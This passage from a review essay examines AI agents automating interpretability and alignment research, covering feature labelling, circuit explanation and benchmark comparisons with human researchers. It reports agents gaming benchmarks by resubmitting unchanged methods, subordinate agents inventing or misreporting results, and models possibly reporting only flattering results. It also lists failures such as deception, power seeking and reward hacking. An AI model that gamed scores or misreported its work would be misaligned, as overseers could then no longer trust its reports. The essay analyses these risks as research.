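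Newer systems choose some of their own tests. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one agent that extracts SAE features and another that proposes, tests and revises explanations of them. *SAGE* (2025) introduced a similar agent for explaining features. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that beat SAGE by 13.1 percentage points at describing what activates a feature. This agent tries short texts it chooses itself instead of scanning a huge collection.

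Liu and colleagues' agent also changes each feature's strength and observes how the model's output changes. Among the features it could describe reliably both as inputs and as outputs, 70.7 per cent had different meanings in the two roles. As a hypothetical example, a feature might activate on the names of medicines and make the model more likely to add a warning. The label "names of medicines" would be accurate, but an auditor wouldn't learn from it how the feature affects the output.

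A label can fail in other ways too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that one description may fit several unrelated features. A feature that predicts whether a text is positive may also have no effect on how the model classifies the text. AI systems can write millions of labels cheaply, but each label is a hypothesis that someone still has to test.

### Explaining circuits

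Since 2023, software has helped researchers find circuits by automatically removing a model's connections and keeping those that matter for a given behaviour. People still had to work out what the remaining parts did. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this step. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had built to carry out known algorithms, such as counting or sorting, so the right answers were known.

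Their agent examines one component at a time. It looks at the component's activity, proposes a role for the component, writes code to interfere with it, and decides whether the result fits the proposed role. If not, it tries another hypothesis. The table shows the scores with four models running the agent.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
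| Components given the right one of five roles | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of written descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose overall task the agent identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent that always guessed the most common role would get 44 per cent of the components right, so the agents did learn something about the circuits. But these circuits have fewer than two components on average. At 79 per cent accuracy, an agent would misclassify five or six of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit. The better models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Their mistakes more often came later, from incomplete tests, broken code or questions they left unresolved.

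Known algorithms also avoid a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) found with published circuits. The paper's agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, seemed competitive with human experts on six circuit analyses, but Claude appeared to have memorised at least one of the published answers and could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that explained a fixed set of experimental results in one pass did about as well as the agent, which designed its own experiments.

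The human answers were also sometimes doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head in a small model as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 ordinary texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published label would have received a lower score.

### Running whole experiments

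Some systems now attempt the whole research process. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that propose hypotheses about AI models, run experiments, check the results and try again. The agents can use 32 standard interpretability methods and a database of 13,000 studies.

One of its findings is about how models distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. If a prompt mentions that James wrongly believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a small model may give Los Angeles as the real location. The agents found an attention head in Pythia-1B that helps the model report what James believes. Switching off that head cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86 to 34 per cent, while accuracy on the facts was still 71 per cent. Switching off other heads reduced accuracy on the facts instead. This is the kind of circuit research that people have done for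 years, and it includes a proper causal test.

Wang and colleagues also gave the system claims from 16 recent papers and asked it to test them without seeing the papers. Three human experts scored its work between 83 and 92 per cent on data, design, execution and analysis, and scored Claude Code, a general programming agent, 9 to 13 points lower. The system scored only 67 per cent on safety topics. Human researchers had already found the claims worth publishing, so the test did not measure how well the system chooses research questions. Wang and colleagues recommend that people keep setting the goals and the criteria for success.

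### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The strongest evidence that agents can outdo people comes from a neighbouring field. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
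| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their group |
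| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing the task |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results on a forum. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

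share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Their methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

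The conditions favoured the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing test results. With that many attempts, luck alone raises the top score. The geometric mean also penalises untested ideas especially heavily, because a poor result on one benchmark wipes out the gains on the others. In Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. But the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggests that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

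Anthropic also cautions that the ten failures are narrower than those that arise in real products, and that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark. It adds that the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and that the improvements might not survive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at the leading companies might have produced better ideas with more time. Their paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

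Very little of the study concerns interpretability. On jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Human researchers had already discovered this direction, and the agents used it as a tool. On sycophancy, the agents changed the model's activations to make it produce better training examples. Nobody asked them to explain why a model flatters or deceives.

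Still, interpretability has tasks of this kind, such as designing an SAE that does well on a benchmark. Agents could take them over quickly, but they would also quickly exploit a bad benchmark. If agents tried 150 equally good SAEs on TPP, one of the noisy metrics in Chanin's audit, the top one would score about 0.15 by luck alone, 60 per cent above average. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

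### Open research questions

Most interpretability questions have no score to measure success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents perform without one. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional money for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

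Both questions were close to interpretability. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model is receiving data unlike its training data, and the agent looked for signs of this in the model's internals.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They had found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on invented or hand-picked data and settled for a weak negative result. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Another tried a few signals inside the model, found none that worked, and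 concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

More money wouldn't have fixed this, since both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and found many of the faults that human experts later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

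Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They also couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model at the time and plan to repeat the test with newer models, so the result may soon be out of date. But it fits the circuit experiments, where agents also proposed sensible hypotheses and then tested them badly.

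### How much faster the whole could go

Suppose that a project takes one person 50 weeks, and that agents can do 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast. Their 40 weeks of work shrink to 4, while the person's remaining 10 weeks stay as they were. The project now takes 14 weeks, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If the agents finished their part instantly, it would still take 10 weeks, so it can never go more than 5 times as fast. In general:

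speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents do and s is how many times faster they do it.

| Share done by agents | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once agents are fairly fast, giving them a larger share of the work saves more time than making them faster. The formula also leaves out any new work that agents create. If the person needed another 5 weeks to check the agents' work, the project would take 19 weeks and the speed-up would fall to 2.6.

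People may still be needed to choose the questions. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, which suggests that people aren't needed to propose methods once the goal is fixed. But people had chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents needed help with the related decision of when to give up on one approach and look for another.

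Computing power could also limit how fast research moves. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try so many methods because each took half an hour on one chip. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and an agent that thinks faster doesn't shorten the experiments needed to observe them. It can run many of these experiments at once, but only if someone pays for the chips.

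Checking explanations is probably the hardest part of the human work to remove. Barez and colleagues suggest, as an example, that experts review a random 5 per cent of automated explanations. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope has over 30 million features, so 5 per cent would be about 1.5 million labels. At a minute each, checking them would take about 12 people a year. Checking a random sample of 1,000 labels would take only 17 hours and estimate the overall error rate to within about 3 percentage points, but the sample would almost certainly miss any particular important label.

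### Fluent but false explanations

Language models write convincingly whether or not they are right. DARPA warns in its AI Forge report that automated explanation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust it too much. The agency wants any such system to include continuous verification, so that helpful-sounding explanations don't become a new source of error.

Barez and colleagues worry most about repeated errors. Human investigators make different mistakes from one another, whereas a single model may make the same mistake about every feature it labels. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which 20 are involved in deception. A model that makes random errors on 5 per cent of features will mislabel about one of the 20. A second model that mistakes every sign of deception for "formal writing" will mislabel all 20, but this adds only 0.2 percentage points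 to its error rate, so it could look far more accurate than the first while being useless to an auditor looking for deception.

They also warn that a model may report only the results that worked, or shape its explanation to suit what the researcher seems to want. They add that errors may reinforce themselves if developers use automated explanations to improve a model and then use that model to explain others. High scores offer limited protection against these problems, since even the random features that Korznikov and colleagues tested scored well.

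Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Much of the work consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so people and agents may miss the same error. A team persuaded by a false solution may then release a dangerous model that it could have held back if it had known it had no solution.

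Researchers can already guard against errors by having different models explain the same feature, intervening on the feature to test the explanation, and including features whose true role they know. Other AI systems can also catch some errors. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge caught all five. These checks help little when all the models share the same blind spot, so Barez and colleagues want human experts to review a sample of explanations without knowing which have already passed.

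### More computing power or more people

The number of human researchers may soon matter much less than the computing budget. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", and present agents as a way around the shortage. The lower cost of agents supports their proposal. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day, although the agents also need chips. A funder can also add agents within hours, while training supervisors takes years.

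However, extra agents may duplicate each other's work even more than extra people do. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, and 95 per cent of those for power seeking shared a different one. The duplication exponent in the idea production function would apply to agents too, and a thousand copies of one model might add few independent attempts. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual proposals, the methods became more original. In the broader behavioural tests, these methods did better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

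Agents could instead make people who can judge results scarcer and more valuable. In the 14-week project above, doubling the agents' speed again would save 2 weeks, while halving the human part would save 5. Before agents were used, halving the human part would also have saved 5 weeks, but out of 50. Someone who needs only 10 weeks per project can also work on five projects a year instead of one, as long as agents continue the work on the others. An additional researcher with good judgement would then add up to five times as much finished work as before, while one without it would mostly add results that still need checking.

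For interpretability, the case for judgement is stronger at present, because agents do best where a trusted score already exists and this field has few such scores. Where none existed, agents left much of their budget unspent and produced poor research. For narrower jobs, such as labelling features or repeating a known experiment on twenty models, a funder may already get more from computing power than from another junior researcher.

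Agents could also change how people acquire judgement. Beginners now learn by doing small projects, the kind of work agents do cheaply. If laboratories stop hiring beginners for these projects, they may have fewer experienced people in five years. Agents might instead help beginners by letting them see the outcome of ten ideas a year rather than two or three. Nobody has yet compared the two ways of training.

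The shortage of judges would ease if AI systems could judge research. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study repeatedly rejected the agents' two papers, but both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. Researchers could test this fairly easily by also giving the reviewers good unpublished papers. One of AI Forge's research challenges is to develop automated judges of scientific work and ways to test their reliability.
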